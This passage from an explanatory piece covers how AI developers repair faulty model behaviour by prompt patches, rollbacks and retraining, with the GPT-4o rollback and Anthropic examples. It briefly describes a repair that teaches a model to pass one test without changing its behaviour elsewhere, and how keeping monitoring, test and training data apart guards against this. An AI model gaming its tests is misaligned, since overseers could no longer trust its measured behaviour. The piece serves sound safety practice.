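| Patch, such as a new instruction in the system prompt | The harm is minor, or users need relief within hours | The fault stays in the weights and can appear wherever the patch doesn't apply |
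| Roll back to an earlier version | The harm is serious and the earlier version lacks the fault | Users lose the new version's improvements |
| Retrain from a clean checkpoint | The team knows the cause and it is in the weights | It is slow, and the new model needs all its release tests again |

OpenAI used the first two in sequence for GPT-4o. It changed the system prompt late on a Sunday, two days after completing the rollout, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours, and the prompt change limited the harm in the meantime. Rolling back would have made less sense for the goblin habit, because earlier models had it too and it did little harm. OpenAI patched Codex and changed the training of later models.

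Patches need the same tests as any other change. Anthropic patched a wordy model by instructing it to write shorter replies, and the instruction made the model worse at coding. A patch can also hide a second fault, as the December 2024 workaround did, so the team should record why it added the patch and test what happens without it.

Retraining before the team knows the cause may reproduce the fault. Even when the cause is known, the repair can teach the model to pass one test without changing how it behaves elsewhere. To reduce this risk, Anthropic describes keeping three sets of material separate. Engineers don't use the monitoring that first revealed the problem to train the model or develop the repair. They build a small, fixed test that recreates the problem and use it to compare possible repairs. The training data for the repair comes from a third source, unlike either of the others.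 If the original monitoring then detects fewer cases, the improvement has probably carried over to situations the repair didn't directly cover.

A gradual release gives the repaired model one more test. If 1% of users receive it first and the service sends 10 million replies, the new model writes about 100,000 of them. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 replies would appear about ten times, while 99% of users still have the old version.
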